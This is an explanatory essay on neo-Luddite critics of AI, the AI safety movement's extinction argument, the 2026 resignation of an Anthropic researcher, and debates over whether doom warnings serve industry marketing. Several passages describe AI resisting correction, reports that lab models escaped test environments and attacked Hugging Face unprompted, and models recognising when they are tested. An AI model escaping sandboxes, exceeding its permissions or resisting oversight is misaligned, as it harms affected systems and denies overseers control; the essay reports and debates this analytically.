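# Neo-Luddite Critics, AI Extinction Warnings and the AI Safety Movement

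## Who the neo-Luddite critics and the safety movement are

Neo-Luddite critics of artificial intelligence (AI) are writers, scholars and organizers who judge the technology by what it does to workers and by who controls it. The AI safety movement is a separate group of researchers, donors, policy groups and campaigners who work to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI, including human extinction. Many in both groups want AI companies to slow down, and by 2026 some of them were marching together. But the two groups disagree about the main danger, and many neo-Luddite critics also suspect that talk of extinction is doom marketing, a way of advertising how powerful the product is.

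### The Luddites and their name

The original Luddites were skilled English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. In Nottingham, where the movement began, stocking knitters served long apprenticeships, then worked at home or in small shops and set their own hours. Factory owners brought in wider and faster machines, hired unskilled workers to run them, and used the cheap output to push down prices and wages. The knitters hated this use of the machines more than the machines themselves, according to NPR's *Get with the times* (2026), and they began peacefully, with letters to newspapers and appeals to their employers. They had no legal unions. When the appeals failed, they sent threats in the name of Ned Ludd, a leader who probably never existed, and smashed the knitting frames of employers who had broken wage agreements. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime,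 the army moved in, and the courts hanged several men. Prosecutors described the Luddites as misguided vandals, and people came to associate the name with that description.

The press was already writing about "Neo-Luddites" in the 1990s, and MIT Technology Review's *Look Out for the Luddite Label* (1997) objected that the label shut thoughtful skeptics out of policy debates. More recent writers have adopted the label themselves. Gavin Mueller, in *Breaking Things at Work* (2021), interprets two centuries of sabotage and work slowdowns as a political struggle by workers to control their own labor. Brian Merchant, a former technology columnist for the Los Angeles Times, retold the Luddite rebellion in *Blood in the Machine* (2023), and in Current Affairs' *Why You Should Be a Luddite* (2024) he described Luddism as "questioning who machinery serves". Jathan Sadowski argues in *The Mechanic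 and the Luddite* (2025) that a critic needs the mechanic's knowledge of how a technology works and the Luddite's knowledge of whose interests it serves.

None of the neo-Luddite critics opposes technology as such. They object mostly to deployment, which means using AI in workplaces and products, and less to development, which means building and training the systems. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) argues that safety protocols and transparency rules for developers are necessary but miss the core problem, which is who decides where AI is used and who collects the gains. It calls for rules on where employers may monitor workers and where AI may replace human decision-makers.

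### The extinction argument

The safety movement's argument starts with how AI is developed. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Developers train such a system by rewarding outputs they like rather than writing out its goals by hand, so its aims match their intentions only in the respects they happened to check during training. People also can't list in advance everything they care about, so even a careful specification leaves something out.

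In ordinary software, a slightly wrong goal is a nuisance, because somebody notices the fault and repairs it. According to the argument, repair becomes impossible once a system is far more capable than its overseers. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running, keeps its present goal and gathers money and computing power, so a superintelligence with a slightly wrong goal would tend to resist correction and be good at it. People would then lose control permanently. They might die because they were in the way, or because the system used up what they need to live. The argument doesn't assume that the machine is malicious or conscious.

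How soon this could happen depends on whether AI can recursively improve itself by building better AI. The researcher Nathan Lambert doubts the argument that it will, but states it fairly in his newsletter, Interconnects. According to this argument, progress is fast and already depends heavily on AI tools, which are superhuman in some fields such as mathematics, so AI will do more and more of the work on its own successors until it surpasses people in every area that matters. Lambert answers that human bottlenecks inside companies will slow this process and that models remain weak at intuition and creativity. He considers the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing. His objection is about how quickly and broadly AI will improve. It doesn't resolve the difficulty of specifying goals, but if he is right, overseers will have more time to deal with it.

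There is some evidence on that difficulty. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Without being asked to, several OpenAI models had coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models. Lambert thinks the models were pursuing an assigned task using abilities their developers did not know they had, which is close to what the extinction argument predicts at a small scale. He also notes that in some cases OpenAI took weeks to find out. Both companies then paused some tests and added monitoring, so the break-outs are not evidence that a system can keep people from ever stopping it.

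### Who belongs to the safety movement

Some of the AI safety movement's best-known members work for the companies they worry about. They study alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and many of them think that if someone is going to build superintelligence, it should be someone careful.

Policy groups outside the companies, such as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, write public statements and lobby governments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, began as a research organization and now campaigns against superintelligence. Its president, Nate Soares, told The Spectator that ten or fifteen years ago people thought it "weird" to talk about AI safety.

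Pause advocates want to halt the development of more powerful AI. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, holds street protests and asks for an international treaty. Many pause advocates see the company researchers' argument that careful people should be the ones building powerful AI as part of the problem, so a critic who attacks "the safety people" for working at Anthropic shares that objection with part of the safety movement.

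The safety movement's funding has affected its reputation. Effective altruists, who try to do the most good by quantitative reasoning, funded much of the early work. An unfriendly sketch on Schneier on Security (2023) describes a technology elite, partly inspired by effective altruism, that dwells on extreme risks and the far future. It also counts Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made today's AI possible, among the safety people.

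### How the two groups came to be confused

Outsiders have long used "Luddite" for anyone who raises concerns about AI. According to The Conversation, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates were jointly nominated for a "Luddite Award" in December 2015 because they had warned about its dangers. Hawking was a physicist, and Musk and Gates were among the richest technologists alive, so they had little in common with original Luddites such as the stocking knitters of Nottingham.

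By 2023 "Yuddite", a pun on Yudkowsky's name and "Luddite", was circulating online. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used it in an argument about whether AI could suddenly escape human control. The pun fits Yudkowsky only in the dictionary sense of "Luddite", an opponent of new technology. The original Luddites feared for their wages, whereas he fears human extinction. He also began as an enthusiast who, according to The Spectator, set out to build AI himself and once welcomed a future alongside superintelligence.

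In early 2024 serious writers also linked neo-Luddism with warnings of extinction. In *How to Prevent an AI Apocalypse*, the economic historian Robert Skidelsky (2024) proposed bringing neo-Luddism and redistribution into public debate as part of an answer to threats that included extinction. Weeks later a Guardian feature by Tom Lamont used the name "neo-luddites" for both Yudkowsky and critics who focus mainly on bosses and wages. Its headline described the neo-luddites as warning of an AI apocalypse, which is a fair description of Yudkowsky, but many of the labor critics reject that belief.

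Use of the word "Luddite" has grown since. In *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intelligence?*, Stening (2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal declared a "Hot Luddite Summer" in 2026 and that a group of young New Yorkers calls itself the Luddite Club. The investor David Friedberg, who advises the White House, uses the name as an insult for the idea that AI will destroy jobs.

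### The public warnings, 2023 to 2025

The safety movement reached a mass audience through a few short texts. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months, but no major laboratory paused. Its questions included whether people should automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones, and whether they should develop nonhuman minds that might replace humanity.

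Two months later, the Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement did not mention work. It also included no specific proposals, so the company heads could sign it without promising anything.

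The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 went further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and the public strongly supports it. The accompanying text listed economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity among the dangers, and put extinction last. A neo-Luddite critic could sign this statement without accepting the extinction argument, which was much harder with the one-sentence statement of 2023.

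### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage in making a language model. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a passage in which he insisted that this was not a marketing stunt and said that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

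Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, for different reasons. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would behave as responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He urged other researchers to stop telling themselves that it was happening anyway. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure around it, not fake, and that he said, as a neo-Luddite critic might, that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems.

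In an interview the next day, reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety but worried that pressure to race would force a company to cut corners. He also said that models now routinely recognize when someone is testing them. He had left Anthropic after only four months, two months before his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

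Colleagues who remained at Anthropic publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He estimated a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more concerned. He added that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards ...". Joe Benton, another safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

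Hubinger also wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, a milder view than Coxon's charge of irresponsibility. He and Marks did confirm that people inside the companies sincerely hold the belief. The 10% figure is Hubinger's own judgment, with no published calculation behind it. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specified loss of control. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, but the survey questions set no such limit, so he is much more pessimistic than the similar numbers suggest.

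People at other AI companies were worried too. Just before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and supported a voluntary slowdown and binding rules. In July, staff across the leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing development. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports more than 1,100 signers, while Nolan reports more than 1,300.

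Coxon's post had over 115 million views by Wednesday, and Fortune (2026) put the figure above 150 million on Thursday. One person can account for several views, but the post still drew far more than earlier departures did. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, with a very similar message, drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million.

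Nick Lichtenberg (2026), who collected those figures in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, thinks the audience had changed more than the argument. Between February and September 2026, American opinion turned against data centers, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on. In one survey, 64% said it was not a good thing to build them rapidly, and 77% worried about electricity rates. If he is right, local grievances about power bills helped spread a warning about extinction. He does not test this explanation, and he adds that a claim can spread because people keep seeing it, whether or not it is true. Lambert says Coxon also did some planning, arranging an exclusive with the Wall Street Journal before he posted. Lambert suspects that Coxon asked safety advocacy groups to amplify the post, but believes nobody involved expected it to spread so far.

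Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister asked for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the post with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. Some of the momentum predated the post, since The Philadelphia Inquirer reported by the next day that Senator Bernie Sanders had recently proposed a ban on superintelligent models. Coxon appeared on national television on September 17, in PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026), after OpenAI had disclosed six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behavior by its models. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026)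 reported that he was due to appear before the New York City Council on October 5, alongside representatives of the AI companies, as the council considered a package of AI bills.

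## The case that extinction warnings serve the industry

When Coxon insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt, he was answering an accusation that critics had been making since 2023. They think a company benefits from saying its product might kill everyone. In their view, the warning attracts money by making the product look powerful, makes the company look like the only competent guardian of something dangerous, and shifts blame from executives to an imagined machine. Writers usually treat these claims as one, but each needs its own evidence because one could be true while the others are false.

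### From criti-hype to doom marketing

The argument was originally about technology critics. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in an essay on what was wrong with their work. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) quotes Vinsel's definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Such critics accept a company's inflated account of its own power but call that power terrible instead of wonderful. Nirit Weiss-Blatt gives an example in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*. Tristan Harris, a campaigner against social media companies, had said that designers' choices would cause two billion people to have thoughts they did not intend to have. Vinsel pointed out that Harris offered no evidence that designers can do this. Weiss-Blatt also cites the journalist Joseph Bernstein,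 who observed that such alarm helps Facebook's sales pitch because advertisers would love a machine that can persuade anyone of anything.

In Vinsel's account, a critic can be sincere and unpaid and still promote a company. But the account requires an inflated claim, so a writer who calls an extinction warning criti-hype assumes that the warning exaggerates, and has to show that separately. The meaning of the word has also drifted. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, uses it for the industry's exaggerated criticism of itself. Vinsel himself continued to criticize outsiders. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, in 2024 he faulted progressive academics for saying they care about harm but studying the latest hyped technologies, which few people use yet.

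In the Los Angeles Times column *Afraid of AI?* (2023), Brian Merchant argued that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, kept saying publicly that his product worried him because it served his marketing strategy. The column appeared in the week of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, just after Altman had said he was "a little bit scared" of his own technology. Merchant wrote that other businesses avoid frightening their customers, but OpenAI was selling fearsome power, so fear did not hurt its sales.

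Merchant's examples included warnings about jobs as well as catastrophe. OpenAI had published research with the University of Pennsylvania estimating that about 19% of jobs would have at least half their tasks exposed to language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Merchant saw this as part of the same sales effort. This view is awkward for a labor critic, because a union organizer who warns that AI will replace her members is also advertising what AI can do. Merchant avoids the problem by claiming only that cheap AI output will devalue the work of copywriters, coders and artists, without necessarily replacing it.

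In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna extended the criticism to the whole vocabulary of extinction warnings. Their book opens at a US Senate forum in late 2023, where Senator Chuck Schumer asked the guests for their "p(doom)", or probability of doom. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call the number a fantasy and the talk around it "a ruse" that keeps people in awe of the companies. Such a wide range suggests that none of the guests were measuring anything, but it gives no reason to favor the estimate of 0%.

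In an interview for KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender said she counts warnings as hype because boosters, who expect AI to solve everything, and "doomers" both present AI as real, imminent and inevitable, and differ only about the outcome. That fairly describes many people inside the companies, but not pause advocates, who campaign because they think people can still stop building it. Hanna's evidence that the two camps are largely the same people is also weak. She said that the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which one of two endings kills everyone, works at OpenAI, but that author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had resigned the year before it appeared.

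Seymour wrote his Jacobin essay in the week after Coxon's post, and he concedes more than the earlier critics. He does not doubt that Coxon and Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who backed him, speak in good faith. But he thinks their belief still serves the industry, because a machine that could destroy everyone sounds as if it deserves a huge share of society's resources.

### How a warning could bring in money

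The sales argument is that when a company says its technology might be catastrophic, listeners infer that it must be extremely capable. According to the Los Angeles Times column, ordinary users then try the service because it sounds scary, and managers worry that competitors will adopt it first. The managers matter more because the large contracts come from businesses. Merchant bases the point about managers on the work of David Noble, a historian of technology, who found that fear of missing out drove much of the factory automation of the 1970s and 1980s, whether or not the machines were useful. Weiss-Blatt adds future employees and investors to the audience.

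In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a communication scholar at Boston College, jokes that if AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some of your work emails. He connects this pitch to the stock market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, each of which could value the company at about a trillion dollars. He argues that companies worth that much need to be selling the most powerful technology in history.

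Other industries don't advertise this way. Newport's *Dear AI Companies* imagines Ford publishing a glossy report that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and regretting that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. Kayser-Bril's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026) notes that even the nuclear industry has always played down its catastrophic risks. The difference may be that a truck catches fire because of a defect, which is no use to the driver, while in the extinction argument the danger comes from the system's ability, which is what the customer is paying for. A truck buyer also worries about his own truck, whereas buying a chatbot does not make an office's staff any more likely than their neighbors to die in a catastrophe.

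The argument that extinction warnings help sell AI is weak where it assumes that customers will take destructive power as a sign of usefulness at work. The warnings are mostly about systems that nobody has built yet, so customers would have to credit today's product with the powers of a future one. Bender calls this habit "citations to the future" and says that buyers accept it for no other technology. Companies can also attract customers and investors by promising benefits. When OpenAI announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July 2019, its statement promised progress on climate change, health care and education. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* likewise finds that claims about AI transforming society are central to the industry's pitch for investment, and such claims need not involve a risk of extinction. The sales argument therefore works only if fear brings in customers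 or investment that optimism alone would not.

### The company as guardian

In the argument about guardianship, the same warning brings the industry trust and favorable rules. Merchant (2024), in *AI Generated Business*, a report for the AI Now Institute, traces this argument through OpenAI's history. In 2015, when Google was far ahead in AI, Altman emailed Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI as a nonprofit with a mission to build AI safely. According to Merchant, this gave the newcomer a reputation for caution that Google lacked. Google held back its own chatbot, partly because it feared public anxiety, while OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and faced little backlash.

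Secrecy begins to look responsible once the public accepts that a technology is dangerous and that one company understands the danger. OpenAI stopped publishing the details of its models in 2023 and said they were too powerful to share. Merchant said in an interview for *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?* (Hendrix, 2023) that the company had given up on making AI democratic and was presenting its staff, who would profit most, as "the safe stewards in the Citadel".

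Critics also argue that extinction warnings bring the industry two regulatory benefits, which are easy to confuse. One is having no outside regulator. In 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said on television that nobody in government could get AI rules right and that the industry broadly could. The other is a strict rule, such as a licensing requirement, that only rich companies can satisfy. According to The Nation, Altman proposed that only firms with the resources to invest in AI safety should be allowed to develop AI. OpenAI could afford to comply with such a rule, but the cost would ruin a small rival. The Nation also reports that Altman threatened to pull out of the European Union over its planned AI law, which suggests that he wanted some rules much more than others. A company might welcome either benefit, but critics often wrongly treat evidence that it wants one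 as proof that it wants the other.

Kayser-Bril, a journalist at the research group AlgorithmWatch, writes that European Commission documents from 2021 listed proven risks of AI and never mentioned the collapse of society. In his account, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the one-sentence extinction statement in September 2023, then seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Some months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. Scientific American describes a similar pattern in Washington in the summer of 2023, when AI executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments that the magazine calls toothless. The order of events fits the theory that extinction warnings serve the industry, but von der Leyen could have had other reasons to soften a law that business disliked.

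The guardianship argument works best against warnings that end in a request for trust or a license, and poorly against calls for a halt, because the leading companies would lose the most from one. Kayser-Bril responds that some executives who signed the 2023 pause letter went on building AI, so a pause may never have been their aim. But hundreds of AI researchers also signed the letter, and the conduct of a few executives is little evidence of what those researchers wanted.

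### Who gets the blame

Bender objects to saying that AI "needs" a lot of data or "is thirsty" for water. She told KQED that people who want to build a system are collecting the data and using the water, and that talking as if the system acted by itself "hides a bunch of accountability" and makes the product sound cooler. Extinction warnings likewise describe a machine that forms plans, escapes and kills, so listeners ask what the machine might do rather than who decided to build it. The executives can then appear as worried onlookers or even, as Bender and Hanna suggest, as heroes out to save humanity.

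The critics' counterexample is the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams. Detroit police arrested him in front of his two young daughters in January 2020 because a search of 49 million photographs had matched his driver's license to footage of a theft that someone else committed. Responsibility is easy to assign in this case, since a vendor sold the police a face-matching system and detectives trusted it without checking. The Nation goes furthest, concluding that Silicon Valley, rather than AI, is the existential risk.

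Seymour makes a more philosophical version of the argument in Jacobin. He says a language model is a fixed mathematical function that runs each time someone uses it, and has no more internal goals than a thermostat. Researchers can talk about its "goals" as shorthand when doing so predicts its behavior, but the goal is then only a regularity they have observed in its output. He says proponents of the extinction argument treat this shorthand, without acknowledging it, as a real cause, a goal inside the machine that can produce further goals such as staying switched on, and criti-hype depends on this mistake.

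This is the most substantial objection in the literature on doom marketing, because it is about the technology rather than who profits from it. It may prove less than Seymour wants, since he grants that describing systems as having goals predicts their behavior well "in a range of tested circumstances". A system that regularly behaves as though it were pursuing something does not need an inner life to do damage, and neither did the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Seymour and the safety movement disagree about whether such regularities would hold in untested situations with much more capable systems.

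Nor do extinction warnings always protect executives. A listener who believed Coxon would blame the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic more than before.

### Whether the warners have to be lying

Critics also disagree, sometimes with themselves, about whether the people giving the warnings believe them.

In the harshest version of this argument, industry leaders don't believe their own warnings. Merchant's 2023 column comes close to this. He wrote that someone who seriously thought his product was ultra-powerful would not attach it to a search engine that billions of people can use, and he called Altman's worry a "schtick". Bender and Hanna reason similarly in a passage that Walters (2025) quotes in *The ouroboros of hype*. They argue that people who cared about the future of humanity would be working to cut carbon emissions, not racing to build ever-larger models that burn more energy. Both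 arguments infer disbelief from conduct. But someone who believes that AI is deadly and that nobody can stop it might behave the same way, hoping to build it before a more careless rival does. Altman gave this reasoning in a private 2015 email to Musk. The email is imperfect evidence of sincerity, because Musk was already famous for fearing AI and Altman wanted his support.

To show that the warnings are insincere, a critic would need evidence such as an internal message in which an executive who warns the public admits that he doesn't believe the warning. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI has released, Musk wanted its launch announcement to appeal to the general public because there was "a lot of value" in having people root for the company. The email shows that he cared about publicity, but he could also have believed the warnings. Merchant himself told Hendrix that he did not know how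 conscious the strategy was and that a reporter should investigate.

In the same interview he described how warnings could come to serve the industry without anyone planning it. An executive says something apocalyptic and gets news coverage. Then *60 Minutes* invites him on, and Musk demands that somebody stop the company, which brings more attention. The executive may believe every word, but he soon learns which words get attention. On this view, warnings are often sincere and spread because they attract publicity. Kayser-Bril reaches a similar conclusion. He compares the AI companies with the cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and agreed to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He says a secret meeting of that kind is possible, but AI executives more likely noticed how well the story worked and pushed ahead. Seymour gives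 a reason why belief itself might favor the industry. If conscientious people think that someone worse will otherwise build the technology, "the risk is the justification" for building it.

This version of the argument requires that warnings bring in more attention, staff or money than other messages do, and that companies repeat them for that reason. Merchant offers a timeline. OpenAI put artificial general intelligence (AGI), its name for AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, at the center of its charter in April 2018. In February 2019 it withheld a text generator as too dangerous to release but let reporters try it, which brought more coverage than anything since its founding. It announced a new for-profit arm a month later, and the Microsoft deal followed in July. The sequence is suggestive, but a company that is always looking for money will make most of its announcements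 close to a funding round. Merchant also mainly tracks the term AGI, which OpenAI used for promises as well as warnings. He points out that the company had moved its emphasis from safety to power by the time of the Microsoft announcement.

By then Merchant had adopted a third position. He wrote in the 2024 report that many people at OpenAI clearly do believe in the risks, but that this is "immaterial" because the risks serve marketing purposes regardless. Serazio likewise says that the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", and that the danger can also be real. Bender and Hanna take a similar position, although they use words like "ruse" and "con". They write that some sellers of AI seem to believe their own marketing, but that what matters is that they can sell AI that way.

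Critics who argue that extinction warnings serve the industry, whatever the speakers believe, must show that the warnings help companies more than they hurt them through public hostility, lost staff and new laws. This is much harder than showing that a warning has some commercial use. The argument also gives no reason to disbelieve or think badly of people who give warnings, because someone who honestly warns of a real danger would serve the industry just as well as a fraud would.

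### Interest and truth

Even if the critics were right and every extinction warning had raised money and shielded executives, it would not follow that AI is safe. Rejecting a claim because of its source is the genetic fallacy. A company that makes smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire, but fires are still dangerous. Some critics come close to this mistake. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes extinction in its standfirst as a story that the AI industry has imposed. That history is also doubtful, since New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* traces the idea to LessWrong, a web forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, six years before OpenAI existed.

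The more careful critics reasonably answer that a speaker's interest is a reason to ask for better evidence. New Lines Magazine says Yudkowsky's years in a community obsessed with one subject call for skepticism, though they do not make him wrong. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators and that most of their predictions have failed. Jones complains that journalists repeated the percentages after Coxon's resignation and seldom asked where they came from.

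How much this matters depends on what a warning is based on. People who accept Hubinger's 10% figure are trusting his judgment, so it is fair to ask about his employer and his field's record of predictions. But anyone can examine the argument that developers cannot fully specify what they want, and it is no weaker for coming from an Anthropic employee. Several of the critics do examine it. Seymour's objection about goals is one attempt, and Publishers Weekly's review of *The AI Con* (2025) reports that Bender and Hanna consider language models incapable of intending to wage war on humanity. If either objection succeeds, the commercial argument can help explain why a mistaken idea spread so widely, but it can't show that the idea is mistaken.

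Weiss-Blatt extends the charge beyond the companies to campaigners such as Yudkowsky, who, she says, sell panic and make their income from it. Yet two of the people she quotes against the warnings worked for Meta, which was also building AI and had its own reasons to want the public calm. Yann LeCun compared AI doomism to an apocalyptic religion, and Spencer Ante said that the leading providers were already taking safety very seriously.

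## What these critics fear instead, and why they distrust the safety movement

Most neo-Luddite critics who dismiss the extinction argument are still alarmed about AI. They expect employers and technology companies to use it to cut pay, strip the skill out of jobs, watch workers and gather power. After Coxon's resignation, Merchant wrote in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) that the people and corporations deploying AI worry him more than AI itself. Many of these critics also distrust the safety movement because of its ties to the AI companies, its money and the future that some of its founders want. A critic could be right about how companies will use AI but wrong about the safety movement, or wrong about the first and right about the second.

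### What AI does for an employer

Merchant thinks investors put billions into AI because its makers promised it would replace workers. In the summer of 2026 he told the podcast host Kelly Hayes, in *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, that a boss can use this promise long before anyone knows whether AI can do the job. By hinting that a machine might take over the work, the boss can discourage an employee from asking for a raise. If the company tries to automate the job and fails, it can hire contractors to do it more cheaply.

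Alex Hanna, who leads the Luddite Lab at the Distributed AI Research Institute, calls AI "a cudgel against the working class" (quoted in Hayes, 2026, *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back*). Hayes says that some people have already lost their jobs to AI, but that employers far more often use it to monitor, control and devalue the workers they keep.

Translation is a good example. Merchant has heard from hundreds of workers, many through his series *AI Killed My Job*, and he describes what happened to translators in a Carnegie Endowment interview, Bateman and Merchant's *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy* (2026). Translators used to write the whole translation themselves. Now an AI system often produces the first version and the translator checks it. The employer then says that checking takes less skill than translating, offers a lower rate, and can look for someone less skilled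 who will accept it. The translator may still have work, but it pays worse and is less satisfying, and the employer can always threaten to automate the rest.

AI output doesn't have to match a professional's work to replace it. Illustrators told Merchant that they lost the most work in places the public never sees, such as art for internal presentations, which many had relied on to pay the rent. A picture that is 60 or 70% as good will do there, because no customer will complain about it. Merchant compares this with the wide frame, a machine the Luddites broke. A skilled knitter made a stocking in one piece. With a wide frame, a less skilled worker could quickly make separate pieces of cloth and stitch them together. These stockings soon came apart at the seam, but factory owners were satisfied with them because they were cheap to make.

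Merchant admits that his sample is partly self-selected, since a series with that title attracts people who have lost work. His interviews are good evidence that employers do these things, but not of how often they do them. Jacobin's *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026) cites a broader source, payroll data in which Stanford economists found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fields most exposed to AI fell 16% in just over a year. That figure doesn't measure the pay cuts, deskilling and surveillance that Hayes considers more common than job losses. Some employers also blame AI for layoffs they wanted anyway, which Sam Altman himself calls "AI washing".

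Jon Bateman, who interviewed Merchant, suggested that the conflict might be between workers and consumers as much as between workers and bosses. Professional interpreters are expensive and tire so quickly that a client sometimes needs two, so a good translation device would benefit customers. Merchant agreed about some uses. A tourist in Japan who reads a ramen menu with a phone isn't taking work from anyone, because no tourist would have hired an interpreter for that. He had no full answer for cases where the cheap service displaces existing workers, but he thought they should have a say in how employers introduce it. That would protect them better, but it doesn't settle how much more their customers should pay.

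On surveillance, Hayes describes a group of teenagers drinking and playing with toy guns in a driverless Waymo taxi. Waymo employees watching through the car's camera mistook the toys for real guns, stopped the car remotely and called the police, who surrounded it with weapons drawn. Hayes argues that a human driver would probably have told them to put the toys away. Waymo had replaced the driver with remote observers who were too far away to judge what was happening.

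### Power, whether or not the technology works

In *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute, which studies the technology industry's power, extends this argument from the workplace to the whole economy. Around 2012 it became clear that AI systems improved substantially with more data and computing power, and the largest technology companies had the most of both. Newer companies have grown up dependent on them, with Microsoft backing OpenAI, and Amazon and Google backing Anthropic. So the institute thinks it matters less whether ChatGPT is useful than whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society. In *The Mechanic and the Luddite*, Sadowski likewise asks whose interests a technology serves.

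*Artificial Power* also explains why AI might make jobs worse even where it replaces nobody. Before software can manage or speed up a task, someone has to break it into steps the software can record. According to the report, this makes working life "more routinized, surveilled, and hierarchical". The report says the industry's plans would do this damage "whether or not the technology even works well", and adds that it often doesn't. Merchant makes a similar argument about Lavender, an AI system the Israeli army has used to select targets. He thinks that, however poorly it chose, it was devastating because it let officers approve targets quickly and feel less responsible for them.

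Some critics define AI as a way of centralizing power. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* quotes the researcher Ali Alkhatib, who calls AI "an ideological project to shift authority and autonomy away from individuals" and toward centralized power. This definition is too broad for some purposes, since it would include an app that a tourist uses to read a menu. But it explains why a better model would not reassure these critics.

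The argument about power is stronger than much of the writing on doom marketing because it doesn't assume that AI is weak. An employer can use a bad system to justify a pay cut and a good one to eliminate the job. Still, the critics have more reason than they usually admit to care how capable AI becomes. Bateman pointed out that if AI is mainly an excuse for layoffs and then disappoints, the problem might end fairly quickly. But if AI keeps improving, employers' threats to replace workers become more credible every year.

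AI Now has also made predictions that do depend on AI being weak. In 2025 it wrote that AI had no profitable uses, even on the horizon, and that the boom was a bubble. Anthropic was then worth $61.5 billion. When it listed its shares in November 2026, its value reached $1.5 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). A high share price doesn't disprove a bubble, but it makes AI Now's concern about concentrated power more pressing.

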